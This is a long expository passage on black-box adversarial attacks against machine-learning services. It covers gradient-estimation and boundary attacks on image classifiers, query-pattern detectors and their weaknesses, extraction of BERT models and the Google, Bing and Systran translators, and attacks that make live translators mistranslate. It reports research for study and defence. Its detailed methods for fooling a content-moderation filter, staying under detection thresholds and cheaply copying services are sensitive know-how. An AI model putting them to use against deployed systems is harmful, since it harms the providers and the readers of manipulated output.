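Some early defences tried to make the victim's gradient useless, for example by training a network whose output hardly changes near its training examples. Papernot and colleagues found that this stopped the fast gradient sign method when it was applied directly to the defended network. Adversarial examples made on a substitute still fooled the defended network, because the substitute had ordinary gradients. Adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data, worked better when those examples were perturbed strongly enough. The victim misclassified 38.54%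 of transferred examples with ε at 0.3 after training with ε at 0.15, compared with 1.31% after training with ε at 0.3.

### Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

A direct search avoids the losses in transfer by measuring the victim's own gradient. If the service returns scores, the attacker can raise one input value slightly, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two answers. The two-sided finite difference gives the rate of change for input value *i*:

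gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here *f* is the score the attacker wants to change, *h* is a small number, and *eᵢ* is a change of 1 in value *i* and none in the others. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 24.1% after the attacker brightens a pixel by 0.01 and 23.9% after darkening it by 0.01. The estimate is (0.241 − 0.239) / 0.02 = 0.1, so brightening that pixel by 0.05 should raise the probability by about half a percentage point. Comparing the brightened picture with the original would save almost half the queries but give a less accurate estimate.

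The number of queries grows with the size of the picture. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and each needs two queries, so one full estimate takes 301,056 queries. At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, that would cost about $720. An attack often needs hundreds of steps, each with a new estimate. Even 100 steps would take about 30 million queries and cost about $72,000.

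*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made the method practical by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. The attack picks 128 values at random, estimates their rates of change with 256 queries, and adjusts them before picking another 128. It also starts with a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the photograph, which leaves 3,072 values to adjust. The target was Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, for which a full gradient estimate would need 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues stopped each attack after 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, and caused a wrong answer on 88.9% of 150 photographs. A white-box attack succeeded on all of them with changes about a third as large.

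For a harder test, Chen and colleagues chose a photograph of a bagel that the untargeted attack had failed on and tried to make the classifier call it a grand piano. The classifier initially gave "bagel" a probability of 97% and "grand piano" 0.0006%. The attack refined its pattern in stages from 32 by 32 to 128 by 128 pixels and first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. When they left out the staged refinement, the attack failed.

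They also compared ZOO with substitute models on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The one-step attack in the table is the fast gradient sign method. The many-step attack is slower and looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

| Task | Substitute, one-step attack | Substitute, many-step attack | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, any wrong answer | 40.6% | 33.3% | 100% |
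| Digits, chosen answer | 7.48% | 26.74% | 98.9% |
| Colour pictures, any wrong answer | 76.1% | 25.3% | 100% |
| Colour pictures, chosen answer | 11.48% | 5.3% | 96.8% |

The gap between ZOO and the substitute attack is too large for tuning to explain, at least when the attacker chooses which wrong answer the classifier should give. The figures are less certain when any wrong answer counts, because Papernot and colleagues had reached 84.24% on digits with a similar method and smaller changes to the images. The substitute attack also needs only the classifier's labels, while ZOO needs its probabilities.

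### Changing many pixels at once

Changing several values together reduces the number of queries an estimate takes. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (2018), Bhagoji, He and colleagues divided the values of each picture into random groups of eight and measured one average rate per group. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 384 groups, so an estimate takes 768 queries and a ten-step attack takes 7,680, compared with 61,440 without grouping. Grouping lowered the attack's success rate only from 100% to 99.0% when any wrong answer counted as a success.

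Bhagoji and colleagues also tried the grouped attack on Clarifai's detector of indecent images. It worked on 20 of the 21 pictures they chose, taking about 200 queries and a minute for each. In a separate attack on Clarifai's content moderation model, they altered a photograph of a syringe and a white drug. The model had labelled the original "drug" with a confidence of 1.0, but after 197 queries it labelled the altered version "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, although a person could still see the drug. Twenty-one pictures are too few for a precise success rate, but the attack on them shows that a paying customer could fool a deployed filter at almost no cost.

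Ilyas and colleagues changed every value in the picture at once, in random directions. For each direction *u*, the attacker queries the model twice, once with a little of *u* added to the picture and once with the same amount subtracted. The difference between the two scores shows how strongly *u* affects the score. The attacker multiplies *u* by that difference, scaled for the size of the change, and averages the results over all directions.

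A picture with two pixels shows why this works. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1), so the score rises three times as fast with the first pixel as with the second. In the direction (1, 1), the score rises at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4, and multiplying the direction by that rate gives (4, 4). In the direction (1, −1), the rate is 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (2, −2). The average of the two results is (3, 1), the true gradient. An attacker tests far fewer directions than a real photograph has values, so the estimate is only a rough approximation, but the attack uses only the signs and can correct its errors at the next step. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 altered pictures per estimate, so their median of 11,550 queries allowed 231 estimates. A single full estimate for the same classifier would have required 46 times as many queries as the whole attack.

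Google Cloud Vision was a harder target than the Google service that Papernot and colleagues attacked, because Google had trained it on its own data and the scores it returned with its labels were not probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues wanted it to label a photograph of skiers "dog", but "dog" was not on the list it returned for that photograph, so they had no score to increase. Instead, they started from a photograph of a dog and moved it toward the skiers in small steps, adjusting the picture along the way to keep "dog" on the list. The final picture looked like the skiers, with no pixel value more than 0.1 from the photograph of them, and the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this one example took about 20,000 queries.

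An attacker can even work without estimating the gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that picks a random direction from a fixed set, adds it to the picture or subtracts it, and keeps the change if the model becomes less confident in the right answer. Their program has fewer than 20 lines of code, and they report that it also works on Google Cloud Vision.

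All these searches depend on small differences between scores, so rounding the scores should hinder them. In the earlier example, 24.1% and 23.9% both round to 24%, so the estimated rate becomes zero. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded probabilities to two decimal places, none of their gradient attacks succeeded more than 28.0% of the time. But they kept the attack's settings unchanged and did not test an attacker who expected rounding.

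Adversarial training gave mixed results against gradient estimation. Bhagoji and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained on one-step adversarial examples misclassified only 2.8% of the examples from a one-step attack, but 76.5% from a forty-step attack. Training on many-step examples reduced the forty-step figure to 11.6%. On CIFAR-10, 54.6% of attacks still succeeded after many-step training, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was 79.1%, compared with 92.4% without the defense.

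### Following the decision boundary

With hard labels alone, the attacker has no score to measure but can still tell which side of the decision boundary a picture is on. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2018, starts from a picture that already gets the label the attacker wants. To get a picture of a cat labeled "dog", the attacker starts with a real photograph of a dog. The attack then alternates between random steps along the boundary and small steps toward the cat photograph, rejecting any step that changes the label from "dog". The picture gradually comes to resemble the cat while the model still labels it "dog". Bhagoji and colleagues report that the attack takes up to 1.2 million queries.

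HopSkipJump, a 2019 method by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, replaces most of the random walking with an estimate of the boundary's direction:

1. Halve the line between the current "dog" picture and the cat photograph repeatedly, as in the search for the lender's threshold, until the picture lies almost on the boundary.
2. Make many tiny random changes to that picture and record the label for each. Add up the changes that keep the label "dog" and subtract those that turn it to "cat". The total points roughly at a right angle to the boundary, into the "dog" side.
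3. Move the picture in that direction, then return to step 1.

At the boundary, each tiny change has about an even chance of flipping the label, so almost every query is informative.

### Combining substitutes with queries

Researchers later combined the two approaches. The attacker makes an adversarial example on local models, sends it to the victim, and uses the answer to reweight the local models for the next attempt. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 local models against Google Cloud Vision and changed the top label on 91 of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each. An earlier method, TREMBA, had needed 8 in a similar experiment. The test was easier than getting a photograph of skiers labelled as a dog, because any change of the top label counted. Even a swap between two correct labels, such as "skiing" and "snow", would have counted as a success.

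| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute (Papernot and colleagues) | Label | Any wrong digit | 800 to 6,400 for all pictures together |
| ZOO (Chen and colleagues) | All probabilities | Any wrong class, ImageNet | Up to 384,000 per picture |
| Grouped pixels (Bhagoji and colleagues) | All probabilities | Any wrong class, CIFAR-10 | 7,680 per picture |
| Random directions (Ilyas and colleagues) | All probabilities | Chosen class, ImageNet | Median 11,550 per picture |
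| Boundary Attack (Brendel and colleagues) | Label | A wrong class with a small change | Up to 1.2 million per picture |
| Local models plus queries (*Surrogate Ensemble Search*) | Ranked labels | Any other top label, Google Cloud Vision | Average 2.9 per picture |

### What the comparisons leave out

The attacks in this table differ in the victim, the goal, the size of the permitted change and the attacker's resources, so their query counts can't be used to rank the methods. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found the same problem throughout the field. They surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker can query, what the service returns, and how much data the attacker has that resembles the victim's training data.

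Suya and colleagues found that some papers had claimed to beat an older attack after giving their own method more help. In one case, only the new attack used pre-trained local models. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same kind of models, the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared. A low query count may therefore reflect good local models more than a better search method.

Many commercial services return scores for only the top few classes, yet Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for this case, by Ilyas and colleagues. They adapted Square Attack, a random search that normally uses all the scores, to make a second. When only the top score was visible and attacks were limited to 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat the older attack at making the classifier give an answer the attacker chose. However, SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than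 both over most of that query range.

An attacker who sees a score can always ignore it, so extra information cannot make the best possible attack worse. The result means that researchers had not yet found good ways to use a single score. It also means the large gap Ilyas and colleagues measured between one score and none may overstate how much protection a provider gains by hiding scores.

The literature is also optimistic about the attacker's data. Most research on transfer assumes the attacker has local models trained on the same kind of data as the victim's, often the same public collection. Suya and colleagues consider an attacker with many loosely related pictures more realistic, but found almost no work on that case. They cite evidence that attacks can be much less successful when the attacker's data doesn't overlap with the victim's.

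Suya and colleagues also object to comparing transfer attacks by the number of steps each takes on the local model, because a step takes longer in some methods than in others and a real attacker has limited time. When they gave every attack the same running time, some of the faster ones could take more steps and succeeded more often than earlier comparisons had suggested.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

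Most direct searches leave an obvious trace in the provider's records. In their ImageNet experiments, Ilyas and colleagues estimated gradients using random changes that were typically around 0.001 per pixel value. When the attacker could see all the scores, they kept every pixel value within 0.05 of the original. The provider would receive thousands of almost identical photographs. *You Only Query Once* (2021) gives this repetition as the reason such attacks are easy to detect.

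In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector that looks for many versions of one picture, whereas PRADA examines the overall distribution of a customer's queries. The provider keeps a record of earlier queries, compares each new one with them, and raises an alarm when it finds too many close matches. Blacklight, published in 2022, uses the same principle.

If the alarm goes off after 50 close matches, an attack that needs 11,550 queries will have made less than half of one per cent of them by then. Even the 197 queries used against Clarifai's content moderation model are about four times the threshold. An attack that averages 2.9 queries per picture, however, would usually finish long before the alarm. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but it would also flag more honest customers, such as those who upload several edits of one photograph.

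Later work found such detectors unreliable against attackers who adapt to them. Detection still makes simple attacks harder, but a provider can't assume that an account that triggers no alarms is harmless.

Direct searches now need far fewer queries. Suya and colleagues report that attacks with access to all the scores can often cause some wrong answer in fewer than 100 queries. ZOO's limit was 384,000, and the 2025 NIST taxonomy gives a figure of under 1,000. Substitutes remain useful too, especially against text models, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can brighten a pixel by 0.001.

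## Copying the translation services of Google, Microsoft and Systran, 2020

Text models are also awkward to copy because text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. Attackers who copied image classifiers often generated queries by altering a picture slightly to move it towards the victim's decision boundary, but no sentence lies a thousandth of the way from "The film was good" to "The film was bad". Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, say that this method does not carry over to text. They tried a version of it with HotFlip, an existing technique for choosing word swaps, and had little success.

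Random queries also looked unpromising. When researchers sent noise to deep image classifiers, the classifiers tended to give most of it the same label, and a copy learns little from thousands of examples that share one label.

Translation adds another difficulty because each answer is a whole sentence. Suppose a service builds sentences from 32,768 word pieces (short words and fragments of longer ones). A translation of 20 pieces is one of 32,768²⁰ possible sequences, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most sentences also have several good translations, and the attacker sees only one of them, without scores. But longer answers also help the attacker, since each translation contains about 20 word pieces selected by the service instead of one.

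### Copying language classifiers with nonsense

Krishna and colleagues copied models built on BERT, a language network that Google had released to the public. BERT's developers trained it on a large amount of ordinary text by hiding words and having it predict them. A company can build a product from BERT by adding a small layer for its own task and continuing the training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. An attacker can download BERT too, so much of the copy exists before the first query.

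The team fine-tuned victim models for four tasks and then queried them as an outsider would. Some queries were strings of words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary, and others were real Wikipedia text. Neither kind required access to the victims' training data.

For tasks that take two pieces of text, the attacker's queries need a little more structure. One model predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the two sentences have nothing in common, the model almost never predicts "follows", and if one is a reshuffled version of the other, it usually does. Krishna and colleagues got a useful mixture of predictions by making the second sentence a copy of the first with three words replaced. For question answering, they drew words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. One result was "How workforce.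 Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?"

The table shows how well the copies did on real test questions when the attacker made as many queries as the victim had training examples. F1 measures the word overlap between two answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
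| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a paragraph | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| Answer yes or no from a paragraph | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

With ten times as many queries, the copies that find answers in a paragraph improved to 85.8 F1 when the queries used random words and 89.4 when they used Wikipedia paragraphs, although the queries still contained no sensible questions. The yes-or-no copy scored 66.8%, only 4.7 points above the 62.1% from always giving the more common answer. Raising its score to 72.7% took 471,350 queries, at an estimated cost of $516.

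Withholding the probabilities had little effect on the copies' accuracy. On the three tasks with a fixed set of answers, copies trained on hard labels were at most 0.8 percentage points less accurate than copies trained on full probabilities. This suggested that translation services, which normally return only text, might also be copied.

Much of the copies' ability came from BERT itself, and training on the queries seems to have taught them how to apply the knowledge of English they already had. Krishna and colleagues also trained a network called QANet from scratch on the same answers from the victim, and it reached only 43.2 F1 with random words and 54.0 with Wikipedia paragraphs. It reached 70.3 when trained on real questions with the victim's answers, so the network could learn more than it had from the nonsense queries. Attackers who started from XLNet, a stronger public model than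 BERT, got better copies than those who started from the victim's own design.

Fidelity was lower than these accuracy figures suggest. The copy trained on Wikipedia paragraphs scored 86.6 F1 against the victim's answers to real questions but only 59.2 on new nonsense questions like those it was trained on. Krishna and colleagues also trained five victims on identical data with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. These five averaged 53.0 F1 against each other on the nonsense questions. On such questions, a copy trained on 87,599 of the victim's answers therefore matched it only slightly better than another model trained on the victim's own data would have.

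Krishna and colleagues tested two defences. The first was a classifier trained to recognise nonsense queries, which was about 99% accurate on the Wikipedia-based ones. A provider could send random answers to the queries it flags, but this would not stop an attacker who sends real questions. The second was watermarking, in which the provider deliberately answers a small share of queries wrongly (0.1% in this test) and later checks whether a suspected copy repeats those answers. On the task of comparing two sentences, a copy repeated 52.8% of the wrong answers after the usual amount of training and 87.2% after longer training, while a copy made without the watermark matched 2.8%. Watermarking can only identify a theft afterwards, and only if the thief lets other people query the copy. The team also expects that a thief who anticipates the watermark could remove it, for example by using different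 queries to make a new copy from the first one.

### Training a translator on another translator's answers

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied publicly available translation services, whereas Krishna and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves. Wallace, Stern and Song collected sentences in the source language, recorded the service's translation of each one and trained a new model on the pairs, so they needed no human translations.

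A translation model writes one word piece at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary. During training, the attacker adjusts the copy's weights to raise the probability of the piece in the victim's translation. The usual measure of error at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the copy assigned to that piece. The error is 2.30 if *p* is 0.1 and 0.11 if *p* is 0.9.

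Developers who distil their own models have an easier job than attackers. They usually have the original training data and can see the score for every possible output, as Krishna and Papernot point out in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* (2020). A developer can therefore train the small model to match all of the large model's probabilities at each position, not only the chosen word.

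### How BLEU compares two translations

Researchers most often grade translation systems with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a system's output and a human translation called the reference. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It combines the four fractions as follows:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

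Here *p₁* is the fraction of single words that match, *p₂* the fraction of two-word sequences, and so on. *B* is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday morning" and a system writes "the committee will meet again on Tuesday morning". Seven of the eight words match, as do five of the seven pairs of adjacent words, four of the six triples and three of the five sequences of four. Multiplying 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5 gives 0.25, and the fourth root of 0.25 is 0.707. The sentences are the same length, so there is no length penalty and the score is 70.7 out of 100.

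Another system outputs "the committee gathers once more on Monday morning", which has the right day. This translation shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its score is 0. In practice, researchers add up the matches over thousands of sentences before computing the fractions, so a zero is rare. But BLEU still counts a wrong day as one wrong word and penalises correct paraphrases.

Inter-system BLEU uses the same formula with the victim's output in place of the human reference. If the victim mistakenly outputs "Tuesday" and the copy does too, the copy scores 70.7 against the human translation and 100 against the victim's output. Ordinary BLEU therefore roughly measures the copy's accuracy, and inter-system BLEU its fidelity to the victim.

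### Rehearsals on local models

Wallace and colleagues first trained their own victim models, so that they could control what the attacker lacked. They trained these models on transcripts of TED talks to translate from German to English. An attacker would not normally have the victim's training sentences, so in some trials the team used three times as many sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. An attacker would not know the victim's architecture either, so the team combined two designs: the Transformer, which relates all the words in a sentence to each other, and a convolutional network, which builds up its output from short runs of neighbouring words.

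| Victim | Copy | Copy's training sentences | Victim's BLEU on talks | Copy's BLEU on talks | Inter-system BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | Same as victim's | 34.6 | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Europarl | 34.6 | 33.9 | 67.7 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | Same as victim's | 34.6 | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Transformer | Convolutional | Europarl | 34.6 | 33.8 | 63.2 |
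| Convolutional | Transformer | Same as victim's | 34.3 | 34.2 | 69.7 |

Changing both the sentences and the architecture lowered the copy's score on the talks by only 0.8 points. The copies also did about as well as their victims on news articles, which neither had trained on. The copies scored between 18.9 and 19.9, while the Transformer victim scored 19.8 and the convolutional victim 19.2.

As a baseline for the last column, Wallace and colleagues trained two Transformers on identical human translations with different random seeds. The two models scored 62.1 against each other. Every copy scored higher against its victim, so a copy can resemble its victim more closely than a second model trained on the victim's own data does. The margin is 4.1 to 7.6 points when the attacker has the same sentences as the victim, but only 1.1 points when both the sentences and the architecture differ, which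 is the situation a real attacker is most likely to face. The paper gives no margins of error, and a difference that small could be chance. Even a tie would be a good result for the attacker, because the comparison model was trained on the victim's own data.

The team also found that a model could learn faster from the victim's translations than from the original human ones. The victim's translations are probably easier to learn because a trained model's wording is simpler and more regular than a human translator's. Two of the copies scored higher than their victims on the news articles, but only by 0.1 points. Later researchers built copies that outperformed the services they imitated by more than that.

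Copying was slower with Europarl sentences, but with enough of them the copy still approached the victim's score on TED talks, even though parliamentary speeches are quite different from talks for a general audience.

### Copying the commercial services

For English-to-German translation, Wallace and colleagues sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Microsoft's Bing and Systran, a translation company. The sentences came from the training set of WMT14, the 2014 edition of an annual translation competition. The researchers trained one large Transformer on each service's translations, then tested the services and the copies on WMT14's news articles, which resemble some of the training sentences, and on TED talks, which do not.

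| Service | News: service | News: copy | Talks: service | Talks: copy | Inter-system BLEU on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

The three copies started from the same English sentences and used the same design, so they differed mainly in which service supplied the German. On the news articles, the copy of Bing scored 4.8 points higher than the copy of Systran, and the services themselves were 5.1 points apart. The quality of each copy therefore depended mostly on the service's translations, rather than on the English sentences or the attacker's training method.

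WMT14's sentences come with human translations, and a company that had trained on those translations could have an unfair advantage on the test articles. Wallace and colleagues did not expect this because, they say, commercial systems cannot use the data. They also checked whether the services scored unusually well on the training sentences, which would have suggested that the companies had used them. The scores were about the same as on the test sentences.

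The inter-system scores for the commercial services are harder to interpret. All three are above 62.1, but that baseline comes from German-to-English models trained on talks. The paper does not report how an ordinary English-to-German model, trained on human translations, scores against Google, Bing or Systran. Some of the similarity between each copy and its victim would probably exist without copying, since two good translations of the same sentence often share words.

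An example in the paper gives more direct evidence that the copies were faithful to the originals. The English sentence describes the photon as "an extraordinarily banal boson". Systran's service translated "boson" as *Sohn*, the German for "son", and so did its copy. Bing's service left the word "messenger" in English, and its copy did the same. Google's service and its copy made neither mistake. The Systran and Bing copies had learned some of the original services' errors, though one sentence isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

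Wallace and colleagues also copied Google's translation from Nepali to English, for which far fewer human translations exist. They left out Microsoft and Systran, which either did not offer this language pair or translated it badly. They sent Google about 100,000 sentences from Nepali Wikipedia and two million from other web pages. On a standard test, Google scored 22.1, the copy 22.0, and the best public system at the time 15.1.

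The Nepali copy is the clearest case of an attacker gaining something valuable. Anyone who wants an English-to-German system can train one on millions of free human translations, including translations of the sentences the team sent to the services. A developer working on Nepali had no comparable collection, but could easily find untranslated Nepali text and turn it into training data by having Google translate it. The copy scored 6.9 points higher than the best public system. The experiment does not separate the effect of Google's translations from the effects of the copy's size and design, but size and design are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

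The team deleted all the copies and the translations they had collected. They also reported the weaknesses they found to the three companies.

### From $12,803 to $10

Wallace and colleagues estimated what it would cost an attacker to get the English-to-German data from two paid services, or by scraping, in which a program enters each sentence into a service's free web page and saves the translation. They found no public price for Systran. The 4,468,840 English sentences contain 640,654,771 characters, including spaces, or about 143 per sentence.

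| Source of translations | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google's paid service | First 500,000 characters free, then $20 per million | $12,803 |
| Microsoft's paid service | One monthly subscription, covering a billion characters | $6,000 |
| Scraping a free web page | 6,207 machine hours at $0.0016 an hour | About $10 |

The scraping estimate assumes five seconds per sentence, for a total of 22.3 million seconds, or about 6,207 hours, on the cheapest computer that Amazon rented out. One such computer would need almost 259 days, but an attacker could rent more of them for shorter periods at the same total cost.

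The $10 figure also depends on the provider not limiting how many sentences one visitor can translate. Many public translation pages had no limit in 2020, according to the paper, but one is easy to add. With a limit of 1,000 sentences a day, one visitor would need more than 12 years to translate the whole set. Such a limit would push most attackers toward the paid services, where the cost is hundreds of times higher.

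None of these figures includes the cost of training the copy. The team trained its models on Google's specialised chips and did not publish a price. The attacker also gets much else for free, including the English sentences, the Transformer design and the training software. Still, Wallace and colleagues put the cost of developing a commercial language model at up to millions of dollars, and even the full price of Google's translations is a small fraction of that.

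### What near-equal BLEU proves

Matching BLEU scores on a single test are weak evidence that two systems behave alike. Google and Systran both scored 32.0 on the TED talks, but Google was 4.2 points ahead on the news articles. The copies scored within 0.5 points of their victims on news and 0.9 on talks, which is more convincing because the two tests rank the services differently.

BLEU is also an imperfect measure of quality. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. A very large number of translations can get the same score, and *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) relays the argument that human judges are unlikely to find them all equally good. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*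 (2019) describes two kinds of English-to-German system that BLEU scores did not separate, although professional translators preferred one of them. Wallace and colleagues did not have people compare the copies with the services, so their scores don't show whether a customer would notice the difference.

Comparing scores from different papers requires even more care. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, processed one system's output and the reference translations in several common ways, such as splitting compound words or leaving them whole. The system's BLEU score changed by as much as 1.8 points, over three times the largest gap between a service and its copy on the news articles. Researchers also use two versions of the WMT14 English-to-German test, one with 2,737 sentences and the other with 3,004, and often don't say which. These differences can distort a comparison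 of the copy's 31.5 with a score from another paper, but they mostly don't affect comparisons between a service and its copy within one experiment.

Inter-system BLEU is better evidence of copying, but the scores of 65.6 to 69.0 are well below the 100 that identical translations would score. The sentence with the wrong day scored 70.7, with one word in eight different from its reference, so many of the copies' translations must differ from the victim's by at least a word or two. Most of those differences may be harmless, such as a different word for "extraordinary", but a BLEU score doesn't show whether a difference is harmless or is a changed date or a missing "not".

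The tests also use ordinary, well-formed sentences, and a copy may differ more from the original service on misspelled or deliberately strange input, as the question-answering copies did on nonsense. Such differences would make the copy less useful to an attacker looking for inputs that the real service will mistranslate, which Wallace and colleagues tried next.

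## Causing mistranslations through the copied models, 2020

Wallace and colleagues used their copies of the Google, Bing and Systran translators to find English text that the live services would mistranslate into German. Translation services make harmful mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. Police arrested a person after Facebook's software translated an Arabic post meaning "good morning" as "attack them". In 2019, Google drew criticism for translating "sad" as "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China. The team wanted to know whether an attacker could find such errors on purpose.

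The attacker is usually the person who writes the text, and the people harmed are those who read it in translation. Suppose a website automatically translates its users' posts. The attacker posts an English message that looks harmless or meaningless, and German readers see a threat, a wrong temperature or a text with its last sentence missing. An attacker might also want to embarrass the company that runs the service.

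### Why the search needs a copy

A translation service returns no scores, so when a changed word leaves the translation the same, the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. Earlier attacks on translation models avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker had the model's weights. Wallace and colleagues had the weights of their copies, so they used a copy to search for changes that helped and sent only the finished sentences to the service.

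A translation network first converts each word piece into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that falls as the copy's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. From the copy's weights, the attacker can compute *g*, the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the sentence. If *e* is the embedding of the current word piece and *e′* that of a possible replacement, the loss after the swap is approximately:

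L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · g

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. L(e) and e · g are the same for every candidate, so the predicted loss is lowest for the word piece whose embedding has the smallest dot product with the gradient. Negative values count as smaller than positive ones.

As a made-up example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The attacker wants a wrong word that the copy gives a probability of 0.001, so the loss is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. The gradient is (3, −1).

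| Word piece | Embedding | Dot product with gradient | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (1, 2) | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Candidate A | (0, 1) | −1 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Candidate B | (2, 4) | 2 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Candidate C | (−1, 0) | −3 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

The rule selects C, but the attacker runs the copy on both sentences and finds that A is better. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and replacing one word piece with another is a large change. Wallace and colleagues therefore took the 50 word pieces with the smallest dot products at each position, ran the copy on every resulting sentence, and kept the single replacement with the lowest actual loss. Then they repeated the process on the new sentence. They report that checking many candidates, at least ten per position, was critical to strong results.

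For a sentence of 20 word pieces and a vocabulary of 32,768, each round takes 655,360 dot products and 1,000 runs of the copy, without querying the service. Wallace and colleagues' published code runs on one graphics card, and most of the experiments take a few minutes. The provider receives the millions of varied sentences used to train the copy and later the finished attacks, but never the long run of nearly identical inputs that detectors look for in direct attacks on image classifiers.

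### Four kinds of mistranslation

In a targeted flip, the attacker chooses one word in the German output and a wrong word to replace it. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the copy's probability for the wrong word at that position, and the search stops when the copy outputs that word. Google correctly translated "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!", but after the team changed 100 to 102, its translation gave the temperature as 22°C (72°F). In another example, an edit to the word "grey" in "I am feeling grey that HK decided to join China" made Systran output *froh* ("happy") instead of *grau* ("grey").

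The search for a flip needs a restriction, because otherwise it can change the translation simply by changing what the sentence means. The published code shows this with a freely available English-to-German model and the sentence "I am sad". When the attacker asks for *froh* ("glad") in place of *traurig* ("sad"), the search changes the input to "I am glad", which the model translates correctly. If the attacker bans the word "glad", the search finds "I am lee", which the model still translates as "Ich bin froh". In their measurements, Wallace and colleagues banned both the direct translation of the target word and its synonyms.

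The second attack, which the team calls malicious nonsense, starts from an offensive or threatening sentence such as "I will kill you". The attacker records the copy's translation of that sentence, then replaces parts of the English while trying to keep the German the same. The search minimizes the copy's error on the original translation and stops just before the translation changes. The team found that the result was rarely an ordinary paraphrase. Google translated "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" as *Ich werde das Land bombardieren*, meaning "I will bomb the country".

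A universal trigger is a phrase that spoils the translation of almost any sentence it follows. The search starts by adding seven random word pieces to the end of each sentence in a batch. It averages the gradient over the batch, which favours replacements that work on many sentences. The loss is the negative of the copy's error on the original translations, so reducing it makes the new translations differ more from the old ones. For Systran, the search produced the German word *Siehe* ("see"), repeated seven times. When the team added repetitions of *Siehe* to "I heard machine translation is now superhuman", Systran returned a garbled sentence about manuscripts coming to the foreground.

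The last attack, the suffix dropper, searches for a phrase that makes the translator omit both the phrase and any text after it. The search again starts from seven random word pieces, but the loss is now the error itself, so it favours phrases that leave the original translation unchanged. The loss is low when the copy ends its translation at the phrase, which is probably why the text after the phrase is also omitted. In an example on Bing, the English text contained two sentences about Donald Trump, then a jumble beginning "kostenfrei übrigens categories", then "the secret code is HX532". The German translation contained the facts about Trump but nothing about a code.

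### How often the live services failed

Wallace and colleagues tested the first two attacks on 200 sentences from news articles. Each sentence's translation contained a word whose opposite was listed in a German dictionary database, and the targeted flip had to turn that word into its opposite. The last column of the table multiplies the transfer rate by the number of sentences for which the attack worked on the copy.

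| Attack | Service | Worked on the copy | Word pieces changed | Transferred to the service | Approximate successes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% | 38 |
| Targeted flip | Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 19 |
| Targeted flip | Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | 35 |
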